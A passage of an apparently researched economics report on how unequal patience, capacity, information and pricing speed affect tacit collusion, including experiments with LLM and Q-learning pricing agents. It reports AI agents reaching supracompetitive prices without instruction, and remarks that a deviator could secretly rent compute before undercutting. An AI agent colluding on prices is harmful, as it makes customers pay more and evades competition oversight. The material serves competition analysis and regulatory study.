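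With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, a constant split that gives the patient agent 20 percent of customers and the impatient agent 80 percent is worth 200 to the patient agent and 114 to the impatient one. Both are better off if the impatient agent serves every customer on the first day and 70 percent from then on, which is worth 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 130 to the impatient agent and 0.9 × 300 = 270 to the patient one. Neither has a reason to undercut on the first day, because the impatient agent already has all the customers and the patient agent would be giving up 270 for 100. The table shows that the split from the second day on is stable.

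Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, derives a similar path, in which the less patient firms start with the largest share of the market and gradually cede it. Even agents with the same discount factor may be able to trade in this way if they will be replaced at different dates. Kim and Morooka (2024), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, study players who join and retire at different times. Players near retirement have few payoffs left, so players can again gain by trading across time, although Kim and Morooka do not examine which trades the players would honor.

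The trade is limited because the impatient agent has to accept less later on. Suppose the impatient agent had every customer for two days and the patient agent had every customer after that. The impatient agent would value this plan at 130, as before, and the patient agent would value it at 810 instead of 270. But on the third day the impatient agent would have nothing left to gain from colluding and would undercut. It must therefore keep a large share of the customers indefinitely, which uses up much of the potential gain. In the charger market, this minimum share shrinks as the agent becomes more patient. But Lehrer and Pauzner show that in some games, players cannot sustain certain trades no matter how patient they are.

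People make such trades in the laboratory. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) had 204 participants play a repeated game in pairs. In each round, a pair could coordinate on an outcome that paid one player 6 points and the other 1, or on the reverse. If they failed to coordinate, both got nothing. The experimenters created impatience by ending a player's participation at random, with a 90 or 30 percent chance of continuing after each round. The players could chat before each game.

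When one player had a 90 percent chance of continuing and the other had a 30 percent chance, 93 percent of pairs gave the impatient player the higher payoff for the first few rounds, usually three, and the patient player the higher payoff after that. When both had a 90 percent chance, 91 percent of pairs took turns. A small inequality also made agreement easier. When both players had a 30 percent chance, both tried to get the first high payoff, and a tenth of conversations ended without agreement. Raising one player's chance to 40 percent reduced this to less than 1 percent.

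The agreement in the game was easier to sustain than a cartel in one important way, because the impatient player had nothing to gain by breaking it in the later rounds. It could take 1 point by cooperating or get nothing by refusing. A seller in the same position could undercut its rivals and take the whole market.

### Agreeing on an unequal split

The average-patience rule assumes that sellers charging the same price can divide the customers as they like. In Obara and Zincenko's model, the firms do this by communicating. Agents that collude tacitly would need another way. Taking turns would not work for the impatient agent in the example, because undercutting would be worth 100 to it and sitting out today would be worth only 43, even if it got every customer from tomorrow on.

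If the agents can communicate, one of them still has to propose the split. *Bargaining in Collusive Markets* (Andersson, 2006) quotes a survey by Levenstein and Suslow, which found that bargaining problems ended about a quarter of cartel episodes and undermined collusion much more often than secret cheating did. In Andersson's model, two firms take turns proposing a price and a division of customers before they start to compete. An impatient firm has a weaker bargaining position because it wants to settle quickly, but it also needs a larger share to make its promise not to undercut credible.

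For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, the second effect is much stronger. Under Andersson's formulas, the impatient firm gets 70 percent of the customers if the patient firm proposes first and 73 percent if the impatient firm does. Without the threat of undercutting, the impatient firm would get only about 4 percent if the patient firm proposed first. In Harrington's earlier model, which treats the bargaining differently, firms split the market equally whenever both discount factors are above 0.5.

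A patient firm also has a reason to propose the deal itself. *Leader-Driven Collusion* (Ortner, 2026) models a cartel whose leader is at least as patient as its competitors and chooses the arrangement it likes best. With one competitor, the leader offers the minimum share, 1 − δ. With two or more, it first serves the whole market, at prices that start below the monopoly level and gradually rise to it, and only then gives its competitors their shares. Ortner points to the cartels in beta carotene, vitamin B2 and biotin, in which the larger producers ceded market share over time to get smaller ones to join and to keep them from defecting. This fits the model if the larger producers were also more patient, for instance because they could borrow more cheaply.

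All these models assume that the agents know how patient their rivals are. If they do not, an agent could profit from misrepresenting its own patience. In the example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 needs only 10 percent of the customers, but could ask for 70 percent if it passed for an agent with a discount factor of 0.3. Pretending to be more patient can also be profitable. *Faking patience with tacit collusion* describes firms that collude when the temptation to deviate is low and cheat when it is high. Such a firm has an incentive to pass for a fully patient one and profit by deviating later, which can prevent or delay collusion.

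### Patience written into a prompt

Keppo and colleagues tested unequal patience in language models. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-source model trained to reason before it answers. Two agents sold the same product at a unit cost of 1, in a logit market with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. In each round, an agent received a prompt with instructions to maximize its discounted profit. The prompt included the agent's cost, discount factor and previous pricing plan, along with up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profits, but not the demand function. The agent answered with a price, a reason for it and a plan for later rounds.

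Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted ones a discount factor of 0. Each kind of pair had ten runs, and each run lasted until prices converged or the 1,000th round ended. Further conditions varied the agents' access to data, learning method and model size. As a check, the experimenters repeated the patience conditions with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs for each. The last column of the table is calculated from the average prices, assuming both agents charged them.

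| Model | Pair | Average price | Compared with competition | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Two patient | 1.80 | +22% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One of each | 1.62 | +10% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Two short-sighted | 1.47 | about 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Two patient | 2.31 | +57% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | One of each | 2.00 | +36% | 96% |
| GPT-5-mini | Two short-sighted | 1.05 | −29% | −175% |

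Keppo and colleagues attribute the mixed pair's lower price to the inequality itself, so they suggest that merger reviews should consider whether a merger would give pricing agents more similar objectives. But the mixed pair's lower average patience could explain the DeepSeek-R1 result equally well. The mixed pair's price was less than 2 cents below the midpoint between the two like pairs, out of a total fall of 18 cents. Its collusion index was 49 percent, slightly above the midpoint of 45 percent.

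The GPT-5-mini results fit their conclusion even less well. The mixed pair priced 36 percent above the competitive level, while the midpoint between the two like pairs was 14 percent above it. Customers paid less to the mixed pair than to the patient pair, but the mixed pair was a much more successful cartel, earning close to the full monopoly profit. The patient agents priced so far above the monopoly level that they earned little more than competing sellers would. It would be rash to conclude that inequality helps agents collude, because there were only five runs per condition and prices in both like pairs were so extreme.

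### Holding average patience fixed

The midpoint is only a rough benchmark, because theory does not predict that prices rise in proportion to patience. In this market, two identical agents using the grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price once their discount factors reach about 0.39. Two agents at 0.475, the average of 0.95 and 0, could collude fully, in which case the inequality would explain the mixed pair's lower price. Simpler algorithms respond more gradually. In *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024), which averaged 100 simulations of Q-learning agents for each setting, collusion increased with the agents' shared discount factor over a range from 0.01 to 0.99. Nobody has published corresponding results for the DeepSeek agents.

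If two DeepSeek agents with discount factors of 0.475 each charged about 1.80, inequality would explain the mixed pair's lower price. If they charged about 1.62, average patience would be enough to explain the lower price, and if they charged about 1.47, inequality would have raised the price. A fuller test would also compare three pairs with the same average discount factor: 0.6 and 0.6, 0.75 and 0.45, and 0.9 and 0.3. The experimenter should test each pair once with an equal split of customers imposed and once with the agents free to choose the split, since theory predicts that inequality hinders collusion only when the split is imposed. After prices settle, the experimenter should then force one agent to cut its price, to see whether the other retaliates and whether the high price returns.

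Such a test would also help to explain why the mixed pair charged more than the competitive price. The model in Keppo and colleagues gives each seller only two possible prices, the collusive and the competitive one, so one short-sighted seller is enough to end collusion. That is no longer true when sellers can choose any price. If the short-sighted agent always picks the price that earns it the most in the current round, the patient agent does best by holding its own price at about 1.64, and the short-sighted agent then charges about 1.54. Both earn more than under competition. The short-sighted agent has no reason to deviate, because its price already maximizes its immediate profit, so only the patient agent has to forgo immediate profit. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent averaged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60, which is fairly close to this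 pattern.

### Whether an instructed horizon is patience

A Q-learning agent's discount factor is part of its learning formula, whereas the language models only read theirs as a number in a prompt. There is some evidence that DeepSeek-R1 used this number as intended. Pairs of short-sighted DeepSeek-R1 agents settled almost exactly at the competitive price, and a patient agent cited its discount factor as a reason to avoid a price war.

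Short-sighted pairs of GPT-5-mini agents, by contrast, priced close to cost, although a truly short-sighted seller would still maximize its profit in the current round. With its rival at 1.05, an agent could have more than tripled that profit by raising its own price to about 1.33. Patient GPT-5-mini agents also charged about 1.04 when the experimenters told them to avoid collusion. A discount factor of 0 may therefore have affected this model more like an instruction to compete hard than like a change in how it values the future.

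An experimenter could check whether an agent acts on the discount factor in its prompt by testing it alone. The agent would choose repeatedly between a profit now and a larger profit next round, with the larger amount varying. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 should wait only if the later profit is at least twice the earlier one. If its choices switch at a different ratio, that ratio gives a better estimate of its patience than the number in the prompt, at least for choices of this kind.

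## Unequal capacity

A seller's capacity is the most it can supply in one period. A compute budget, a rate limit or a cap on the number of tasks it may take limits an AI agent's capacity. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of agents a person can deploy as one dimension of inequality between users, alongside access to agents and the quality of those agents.

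Capacity affects the condition for collusion in two ways. A deviator's capacity limits how many customers it can take from its rivals, which lowers D. The rivals' capacity limits how many they can take back afterwards, which raises N.

Suppose three AI agents sell transcripts. Each hour, 100 customers will each pay up to 1 euro for one transcript, and an extra transcript costs the agents nothing. If every agent could serve all the customers, the critical discount factor would be 0.67, as for three charger shops. With a rate limit of 60 transcripts an hour, an agent earns 33.3 euros an hour from colluding and 60 from undercutting. The other two can serve all the customers without it, so it would still earn nothing during punishment, and the critical discount factor falls to (60 − 33.3)/60 = 0.44.

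With a limit of 40, the other two agents can serve only 80 customers. The remaining 20 are the third agent's residual demand, the customers it keeps however low its rivals' prices are. It can charge them 1 euro each, so N is 20 and the critical discount factor is (40 − 33.3)/(40 − 20) = 0.33. It is also 0.33 with a limit of 50, where D is 50 and N is 0. *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003) shows that, as long as equal sellers cannot serve the whole market when one of them is missing, extra capacity increases the temptation and the punishment in amounts that leave the critical discount factor unchanged.

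### A seller the others cannot replace

Compte and colleagues then let capacities differ. Let M be the number of customers, k the capacity of the largest seller and K the total capacity, counting no seller's capacity beyond M because nobody can serve more customers than there are. The critical discount factor is

**1 − M/K** if the other sellers can serve the whole market without the largest, and **k/K** if they cannot.

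In the first case, moving capacity from one seller to another makes no difference unless it takes a seller's capacity past M. In the second, collusion becomes harder as the largest seller's capacity grows.

Suppose one of the three agents has a limit of 120 and the others 30 each, which keeps the total at 180. The small agents can serve only 60 of the 100 customers between them, so the large agent can always earn at least 40 euros by charging 1 euro. It never charges less than 0.40, because it would then earn less than 40 even if it served all 100 customers. A small agent can therefore earn almost 12 by selling its 30 transcripts at just under 0.40. When the three compete, they vary their prices at random, and on average the large agent earns 40 and each small agent earns 12.

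Collusion is easiest to sustain if the large agent serves 62.5 customers and each small agent 18.75 on average. The large agent then needs a discount factor of (100 − 62.5)/(100 − 40) = 0.625, and the small agents need (30 − 18.75)/(30 − 12), which is also 0.625. Collusion would be harder to sustain if customers were divided in proportion to the full rate limits, because the large agent would get 67 customers and need only 0.56, but the small agents would get 17 each and need 0.74.

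The table applies the same calculation to other ways of dividing a capacity of 180.

| Capacities | Customers only the largest can serve | Critical discount factor | Average price without collusion (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 80, 50, 50 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 90, 45, 45 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 100, 40, 40 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 120, 30, 30 | 40 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 150, 15, 15 | 70 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

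Inequality has no effect until the small agents can no longer serve the market by themselves. Beyond that point, it makes collusion harder but also raises the price customers pay when the agents compete. With capacities of 150, 15 and 15, preventing collusion would save each customer only 9 cents. Customers do best under competition in the top two rows, where collusion is also easiest to sustain.

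These figures depend on how the sellers punish. Compte and colleagues assume that each seller's share of customers stays the same, even during punishment. In the 120, 30 and 30 example, the grim trigger leads to the same payoffs, so 0.625 holds for both. If the agents could hold one another to the lowest payoffs that each can secure alone, which are 40 for the large agent and nothing for the small ones, the critical discount factor would be 0.50. But they cannot do so credibly, because the large agent would have to charge nothing, period after period, to leave a small agent with nothing, when it could earn 40 by ignoring the plan. Harsher punishments may therefore bring the figure below 0.625, but not down to 0.50.

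Inequality can also help collusion when capacity far exceeds demand. Three agents that can each serve all 100 customers need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to collude. If one can serve 200 and the others 50 each, total capacity is still 300, but they need only 0.50. The two small agents can serve the whole market together, so they can punish the large one fully, and neither can take more than 50 customers by deviating.

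Compte and colleagues applied their formula to Nestlé's 1992 bid for the bottled-water company Perrier. They estimated that Perrier could supply more than twice what the French market bought, while Nestlé and a third company, BSN, could each supply about a third of what it bought. Before the merger, the critical discount factor was 0.59. The merger alone would have raised it to 0.75, because BSN could not have replaced the merged company. Nestlé planned to transfer the Volvic spring to BSN, which would have created two companies that could each serve the whole market and lowered the figure to 0.50. The European Commission allowed the merger and the transfer on condition that Nestlé also sell brands and water sources to a new competitor, raising the figure to 0.61. The Commission had ruled out the merger without the Volvic transfer because it would have created a dominant company, although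 that version was the least favorable to collusion.

### When the smallest seller matters

The smallest seller's capacity has no separate effect in the formula above, but it does in *Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers* (Vasconcelos, 2005). In that model, firms choose quantities, and each owns a different share of an asset that lowers its cost of producing more. The smallest firm has the strongest incentive to abandon the collusive arrangement and the largest has the strongest incentive to abandon a punishment, so collusion becomes harder if the smallest firm shrinks or the largest grows. *Collusion under Private Monitoring with Asymmetric Capacity Constraints* (Garrod and Olczak, 2014) reaches the same conclusion for sellers that can cut prices secretly.

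A small firm may also be too limited to deviate at all. *Collusion Sustainability with a Capacity Constrained Firm* (Madio and Pignataro, 2022) studies three firms that choose quantities, two of them with unlimited capacity, and finds that as the third firm's capacity grows, collusion becomes harder and then easier. For example, suppose the price is 120 minus the total quantity, production is free and the firms use the grim trigger. With no third firm, the two large firms need a discount factor of at least 0.53 to sustain collusion. They need 0.82 if the third firm can produce 20 units, and 0.57 if it can produce 30 or more.

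With a capacity of 20 units, the small firm sells everything it can make even while colluding, so it can't deviate. The large firms have to cut their own output to make room for it, which makes them more tempted to cheat. With a capacity of 30 units, the small firm still sells 20 while colluding, but it will use the other 10 if collusion ends, so the large firms have more to lose.

### Small sellers outside the cartel

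All the arrangements so far include every seller, but many real cartels do not. *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* (Bos and Harrington, 2010) cites a study of 54 international cartels, 53 of which left out some producers. The citric acid cartel of the 1990s started with 60 percent of world production and did not include the Chinese suppliers. A vitamin B1 cartel also did not include the Chinese suppliers of that product, and its share of the world market fell from 70 to 52 percent in three years as they expanded.

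In Bos and Harrington's model, the members of a partial cartel restrict their sales to keep the price up. Outsiders charge slightly less and sell all they can produce. A seller that joins helps raise the price but gives up some of its own sales. A small enough seller stays outside because joining would barely raise the price but would still reduce its sales. Larger sellers are more willing to join.

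Suppose eight sellers can each supply 20 units, production is free, and customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p. If four of them collude, the other four sell 80 units, which leaves 20 − p units for the colluders to sell. The colluders earn the most at a price of 10, selling 10 units between them. Each colluder then earns 25, and each outsider earns about 200.

The members nevertheless stay, because if one left, the outsiders could supply 100 units and the price would fall to zero. No outsider wants to join either, because a cartel of five would charge 20 and each member would earn only 80. All eight sellers would be better off colluding at a price of 50, where each would earn about 312, but any one of them could then leave and earn 800.

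In the unequal case, total capacity is the same, but one seller can supply 40 units, five can supply 20 each and two can supply 10 each. The largest seller and two of the middle ones can form a stable cartel. This cartel has three members instead of the four in the equal case, but it controls the same 80 units, so the price is again 10. In both cases the members need a discount factor of at least 0.875, because each sells only an eighth of its capacity and could sell all of it by undercutting.

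A seller outside a cartel can become willing to join if it grows. In another of Bos and Harrington's examples, two sellers have 40 units of capacity each, three have 20 and three have 10. The two largest collude at a price of 5. If two of the sellers with 20 units merge, the merged seller is as large as each member and prefers to join them. The price then rises from 5 to 25.

Law enforcement also affects which sellers join a cartel. *Competition Policy and Cartel Size* (Bos and Harrington, 2014) adds an authority that is more likely to discover a cartel with more members. Small sellers then drop out of the largest stable cartels, because they add to the risk of discovery but hardly affect the price. But if customers respond little to price, the smallest stable cartels need more members to survive, and the price can go up.

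### A laboratory test with people

In *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion* (2008), Fonseca and Normann tested the theory of Compte and colleagues on 60 people, each playing a seller. Every market had 300 simulated customers willing to pay up to 100, and a total capacity of 402. The experimenters varied the number of sellers and how capacity was split among them, with six markets for each of four arrangements. Each group played at least 30 rounds together, after which each round had a five-in-six chance of leading to another. The players knew the rules and saw all prices and profits after every round.

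In the table, the last column converts the average price from the eleventh round on into the collusion index.

| Capacities | Critical discount factor | Predicted price without collusion | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134, 134, 134 | 0.33 | 32.0 | 64.7 | 48% |
| 160, 134, 108 | 0.40 | 47.9 | 43.6 | −8% |
| 201, 201 | 0.50 | 66.0 | 78.4 | 37% |
| 268, 134 | 0.67 | 83.0 | 73.4 | −57% |

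For a given number of sellers, unequal capacity lowered prices by about 12 points on average. The theory predicts that if the sellers had simply competed, prices would have been higher in the unequal markets than in the equal ones, so weaker collusion is a natural explanation for the drop. The effect was large even with three sellers, where the inequality was modest.

Other results fit the theory less well. Sellers in two-seller markets charged about 20 points more than those in three-seller markets, although their higher critical discount factors should have made collusion harder. The five-in-six chance of continuing corresponds to a discount factor of 0.83, which was high enough for collusion to be possible in all four arrangements. The theory therefore does not explain why only the equal sellers priced above the competitive prediction. Fonseca and Normann doubt that those sellers were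 colluding in a strict sense. In the equal markets, all sellers chose the same price in only 12 of 480 cases, and never in two rounds in a row.

In the experiment, merging two of the three equal sellers would create the market with capacities of 268 and 134. The average price there was 73.4, compared with 64.7 among the three equal sellers, though this difference was not statistically significant. Unequal capacity made the two sellers less collusive, but customers did not pay less than they did with three equal sellers.

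### Learning agents with limited output

Software agents can also learn to collude when their output is limited. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) had learning agents bid on behalf of four generators in a simulated power network. Nobody instructed the agents to collude, but in some cases they kept profits above the competitive level and showed signs of tacit collusion. In others, profits were high without clear signs of collusion. The paper therefore proposed several tests, including a forced deviation like the one Calvano and colleagues used. High profits are especially weak evidence of collusion in such a market, because a generator with enough residual demand can raise its price on its own.

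An agent with a rate limit can punish others again once the limit resets, but an agent that has spent its total compute budget can no longer punish anyone. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, simulated airlines with a fixed number of seats to sell before departure. Punishment is credible only while enough time and seats remain. In theory, the departure deadline rules out collusion altogether. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last period, so everyone competes then. The threat of punishment therefore can't deter a price cut in the period before, and so on back to the start. The learning agents colluded anyway, after meeting the same opponents over many flights.

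An agent that runs out of stock early also stops competing for customers, who then buy from agents with stock left. If one agent has much more stock than the others, it can wait until they sell out and then charge whatever the remaining customers will pay.

### Unequal compute, rate limits and task shares

Comparing total demand with the other members' combined rate limits can show whether a group of AI agents is able to punish its largest member. In the transcript market, agents with limits of 120, 30 and 30 leave 40 customers that only the largest can serve. If demand fell to 60 customers at the same prices, the two small agents could serve everyone and punish the large one fully, and the critical discount factor would drop from 0.625 to 0.50. The others may therefore be able to punish a dominant agent only when demand is low.

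The large agent also has less reason to collude as its lead grows. With limits of 120, 30 and 30, it earns 62.5 euros an hour with collusion and 40 without it. With limits of 150, 15 and 15, it earns about 77 with collusion and 70 without it. The effort or risk of coordinating could outweigh so small a gain.

Fixed task shares can remove an agent's incentive to undercut the others. Suppose a dispatcher gives each of three agents a third of the jobs and lets none take more, perhaps to avoid depending on one vendor. An agent that lowers its price then gains no jobs, so all three can charge the full price without any threat of punishment. Tight rate limits have a similar but weaker effect. Measures that keep agents equal by limiting how much each may do can therefore make collusion easier.

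The comparison with firms is weakest where capacity can change quickly. Compte and colleagues and Bos and Harrington treat capacity as fixed, which suits a water spring or a power plant. But the operator of an AI agent can often rent more compute or start more copies within minutes. The effect on collusion depends on who can expand first. If all three transcript agents can expand at once and at negligible cost, each can serve the whole market, and the critical discount factor rises from 0.625 to 0.67. If extra compute arrives only in the next period, a deviator is limited to its existing capacity when it cuts its price, while its rivals can expand in time to punish it fully. The critical discount factor instead falls to 0.375, lower than for three equal agents with fixed limits of 60. A deviator could avoid its capacity limit by secretly renting compute before it cuts its price.

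Rented compute also costs money. If the capacity for one more transcript costs the small agents 0.30 euros while the large agent runs on its owner's hardware, the small agents are like the high-cost translation agent, which could hold its rival to zero profit only by pricing below its own cost. If the small agents rent from the large agent's operator, the operator could also protect its agent by refusing to rent them more compute.

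Partial cartels are especially vulnerable to expansion by outsiders. In the example with eight sellers, the outsiders sell all 80 of their units at a price of 10, so each has a reason to expand if the compute for an extra unit costs less than 10. If outsiders added another 20 units, the members would have no customers at any price above zero. A small group of agents can keep prices high only while something stops the others from growing, such as a shortage of compute or a limit on the number of copies.

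## Unequal information, speed and learning methods

In the examples so far, the other agents always notice a deviation before the next period. In practice, an agent may not see its rivals' prices, may see them late, or may respond to them in ways its rivals cannot predict.

### Deviations that go unnoticed

Suppose an agent's rival notices a deviation only with probability r. If the rival notices, both agents compete from then on and the deviator earns N per period. If not, collusion continues and it earns C. Deviating for one period is then worth

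D + δ(rN + (1 − r)C)/(1 − δ),

while colluding is worth C/(1 − δ). The agent does at least as well by colluding if D − C ≤ δr(C − N)/(1 − δ), which rearranges to

**δ ≥ (D − C)/((D − C) + r(C − N)).**

Keppo and colleagues derive this condition for two sellers, assuming that neither ever wrongly suspects the other. If r is 1, it matches the original condition. If r is 0, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. In the charger market, a shop gains 50 euros by deviating and loses 50 a day under punishment, so the critical discount factor is 1/(1 + r). This is 0.5 if the rival notices every deviation, 0.67 if it notices half and 0.8 if it notices a quarter.

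How much an agent must value future profits to keep colluding depends on how often its rival notices its price cuts. Suppose agent A notices every price cut by agent B, but B notices only a quarter of A's. B then needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep colluding, and A needs at least 0.8. The better-informed agent is more tempted to deviate because its rival misses most of its price cuts.

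| Price cuts A notices | Price cuts B notices | Critical discount factor, even split | Critical discount factor, best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If customers are split evenly, the unequal pair needs as much patience to collude as two poorly informed agents, so A's better information does not help. The pair needs less patience if A gets two thirds of the customers, because A then has less to gain by cheating and more to lose. Even then, the pair needs slightly more patience than two agents that each notice 62.5 percent of price cuts, the average for the unequal pair.

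A charger shop would normally notice that a rival had undercut it, because it would sell nothing that day. Undercutting is easier to hide where sales also vary for other reasons, or where a price cut takes only some of the other shop's customers.

### An agent that cannot see its rival's prices

Keppo and colleagues tested unequal information by pairing two of their patient DeepSeek-R1 agents and hiding the rival's past prices from one. Over ten runs, the average price was 7 percent above the competitive level, compared with 22 percent when both agents saw each other's prices. Assuming both agents charged the average price, the collusion index was about 36 percent, down from 91 percent.

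In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the uninformed agent chose a price of 1.60 in the second round and stayed there. The informed agent tried 1.65 in the seventh round, but its rival did not follow. In the 41st round, the informed agent began to test 1.55, and it eventually settled there. It explained that its rival's steady price let it win customers by charging slightly less.

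When a rival charges 1.60, the most profitable price for a single round is about 1.53. The informed agent was patient, but it priced almost like a short-sighted seller. Even a patient agent has no reason to avoid undercutting a rival that will not react.

At these prices, the informed agent earned about 0.28 per round and the uninformed one 0.25. Both would have earned 0.33 at the price of 1.80 that fully informed pairs reached. The informed agent could therefore have gained from letting its rival see its prices, if that had led to the higher price. Keppo and colleagues relate their result to the US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, over the use of competitors' nonpublic data in pricing algorithms. The experiment supports the idea that such data can help sellers coordinate, although the information it withheld was a rival's posted prices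 rather than confidential data.

The remaining 7 percent is less clearly collusion. The uninformed agent could have earned slightly more by lowering its price to about 1.51, so it may have charged too much because it stopped searching for a better price. The experimenters did not force a price cut to see whether either agent would punish it.

The experiments also did not include a pair in which both agents lacked price data. The lower price could therefore come from the gap in information between the agents or from their having less information overall. The theory supports the second explanation if the agents split the customers evenly, since the third and fourth rows of the table have the same critical discount factor.

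The pattern differed again in five runs with GPT-5-mini, where the information gap reduced the price from 57 to 42 percent above the competitive level. The lower price was closer to the monopoly price, so the collusion index rose from 14 to about 83 percent. When the experimenters told the agents to avoid collusion, the gap instead raised prices. Pairs with unequal data averaged 1.44, close to the competitive price, while fully informed patient pairs priced close to cost.

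### Secret price cuts by small sellers

Sellers that can't see each other's prices can still look for signs of cheating in their own sales. Suppose three agents can supply 50, 40 and 10 transcripts an hour, and 90 customers come. If all three charge the same price and the customers divide in proportion to capacity, the largest agent sells 45. If the smallest agent secretly undercuts the others, it sells 10 instead of 9, and the largest agent's sales fall to 44.4. The largest agent's sales would fall by the same amount if all three charged the same price but the market had about one fewer customer.

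A secret price cut is easier to detect when capacities are 40, 30 and 30. If one of the smaller agents undercuts the others, the largest agent's sales fall from 36 to 34.3, the same drop as if the market had lost about four customers.

*Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms* (Garrod and Olczak, 2017) analyzes such a market. Sellers start a price war of limited length whenever their sales fall to a level that a secret price cut could explain. If demand varies little, only a real price cut can push sales that low, so the threat of a price war is enough to deter cheating and no price wars occur. If demand varies more, weak demand also sets off price wars when nobody has cheated.

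These false alarms become more frequent, and collusion less profitable, as the smallest seller gets smaller. Increasing the size of the largest seller weakens the punishment, for the reasons given in the previous section. The sizes of the sellers in between do not matter. However, if demand varies enough, equal sellers that collude charge less on average than very unequal sellers that compete, because price wars keep interrupting the collusion.

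Sellers could avoid unnecessary price wars by telling each other how much they sold, but they would risk a fine. Garrod and Olczak (2016) find in *Collusion, Firm Numbers and Asymmetries Revisited* that sharing this information adds the least to profits when there are two equal sellers, and more as the smallest seller shrinks. Equal sellers can do fairly well without talking. This may help explain why many prosecuted cartels have members of unequal size. A search for incriminating messages between AI agents could also miss equal agents that collude tacitly.

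### A faster agent can raise prices without collusion

An agent that learns of a price change late also responds late, so delayed information works much like slow pricing. If one agent can react to its rival's price after 15 minutes and the rival needs an hour, the first agent has the same advantage whether the rival is slow to see prices or slow to change them.

Online retailers differ widely in how quickly they can change prices. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them only once a week, early on Sunday mornings. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more.

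Brown and MacKay explain how such a gap can raise prices without collusion. A slow seller knows that a faster rival will quickly respond to any price cut, so it has less to gain from one and charges more. The faster seller can then charge more too while still undercutting it. Their model, fitted to the retailers' average prices and market shares, implies that prices were 5 percent higher on average than they would have been if all five had set prices simultaneously.

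In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) also let the fast seller commit to a pricing rule for many periods. The table uses their numerical example, in which two sellers with no costs offer similar but not identical products.

| Situation | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's profit | Slow seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition at equal speed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
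| Fast seller reacts at once | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Fast seller reacts at once and commits to a rule | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Full collusion | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the fast seller commits to charging 1.93 as long as the slow seller charges 2.15, and otherwise to charging whatever earns it the most against the slow seller's price. The slow seller cares only about its current profit, but it still can't do better than charge 2.15. The fast seller needs the commitment because it could briefly earn more by cutting its price to about 1.38 while the slow seller charges 2.15. Brown and MacKay call this coercion, and the slow seller earns barely more than it would under ordinary competition.

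A fast seller can push up a slow seller's price by matching part of every cut, which makes cutting look unprofitable. This works even if the slow seller doesn't understand the rule, sees only its own prices and profits, and adjusts its price step by step. In simulations with a rival that learns, Brown and MacKay found that prices quickly converged to the coercive outcome.

A speed advantage also changes the conditions for ordinary collusion. At equal speed, a seller that deviates from the collusive price of 2 does best by charging about 1.33, which earns it 1.33 for one period. To sustain collusion under the grim trigger, each seller therefore needs a discount factor of at least (1.33 − 1)/(1.33 − 0.75) = 0.57. If one seller can react at once, its slow rival can earn at most 0.76 in the period when it deviates, less than the 1.00 it earns by colluding. The slow seller will therefore collude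 even if it places no value on future profits.

The fast seller, however, can undercut and keep its advantage until the slow one next changes its price. It also earns 0.82 instead of 0.75 if collusion ends. Its critical discount factor rises to (1.33 − 1)/(1.33 − 0.82) = 0.65. Unequal speed therefore makes collusion harder if the fast seller's discount factor is between 0.57 and 0.65, but easier if the fast seller is patient and the slow one is not. Even when collusion fails, customers pay 5 to 14 percent more than if the sellers were equally fast.

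### Agents that update at different times

Experiments with Q-learning seem at first to point the other way. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) had two Q-learning agents change their prices at random times, and varied the probability that both would update at the same moment from 0 to 1. The agents colluded less when they updated separately.

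How much less the agents colluded when they updated separately depended on what they could see. If they knew the rival's current price, they still colluded strongly and punished price cuts. If they knew only the rival's average price since their own last update, collusion largely disappeared, and they reacted to price cuts much as untrained agents did.

Agents without memory also needed to update together to reach high prices. They can't punish each other, but they can still end up charging high prices because of how they learn. When both charge low prices, each gradually lowers its estimate of what a low price earns. Its estimate for the high price stays the same, because it revises only the estimate for the price it charges, so the high price eventually looks better. If both agents update together, they tend to switch at the same time, and each finds that the high price earns more. If only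 one updates, it raises its price while its rival still charges the low one, loses customers and goes back to the low price.

This is consistent with Brown and MacKay, because both agents in these experiments updated equally often on average and only the timing varied. A fast seller in Brown and MacKay's model can repeatedly react before its rival's next move, whereas here either agent might happen to move next. Prices rise in their model without two learning agents having to discover how to collude, but the fast seller must see its rival's current price. That information also kept the Q-learning agents colluding. Updating one Q-learning agent more often than the other would test the effect of speed more directly.

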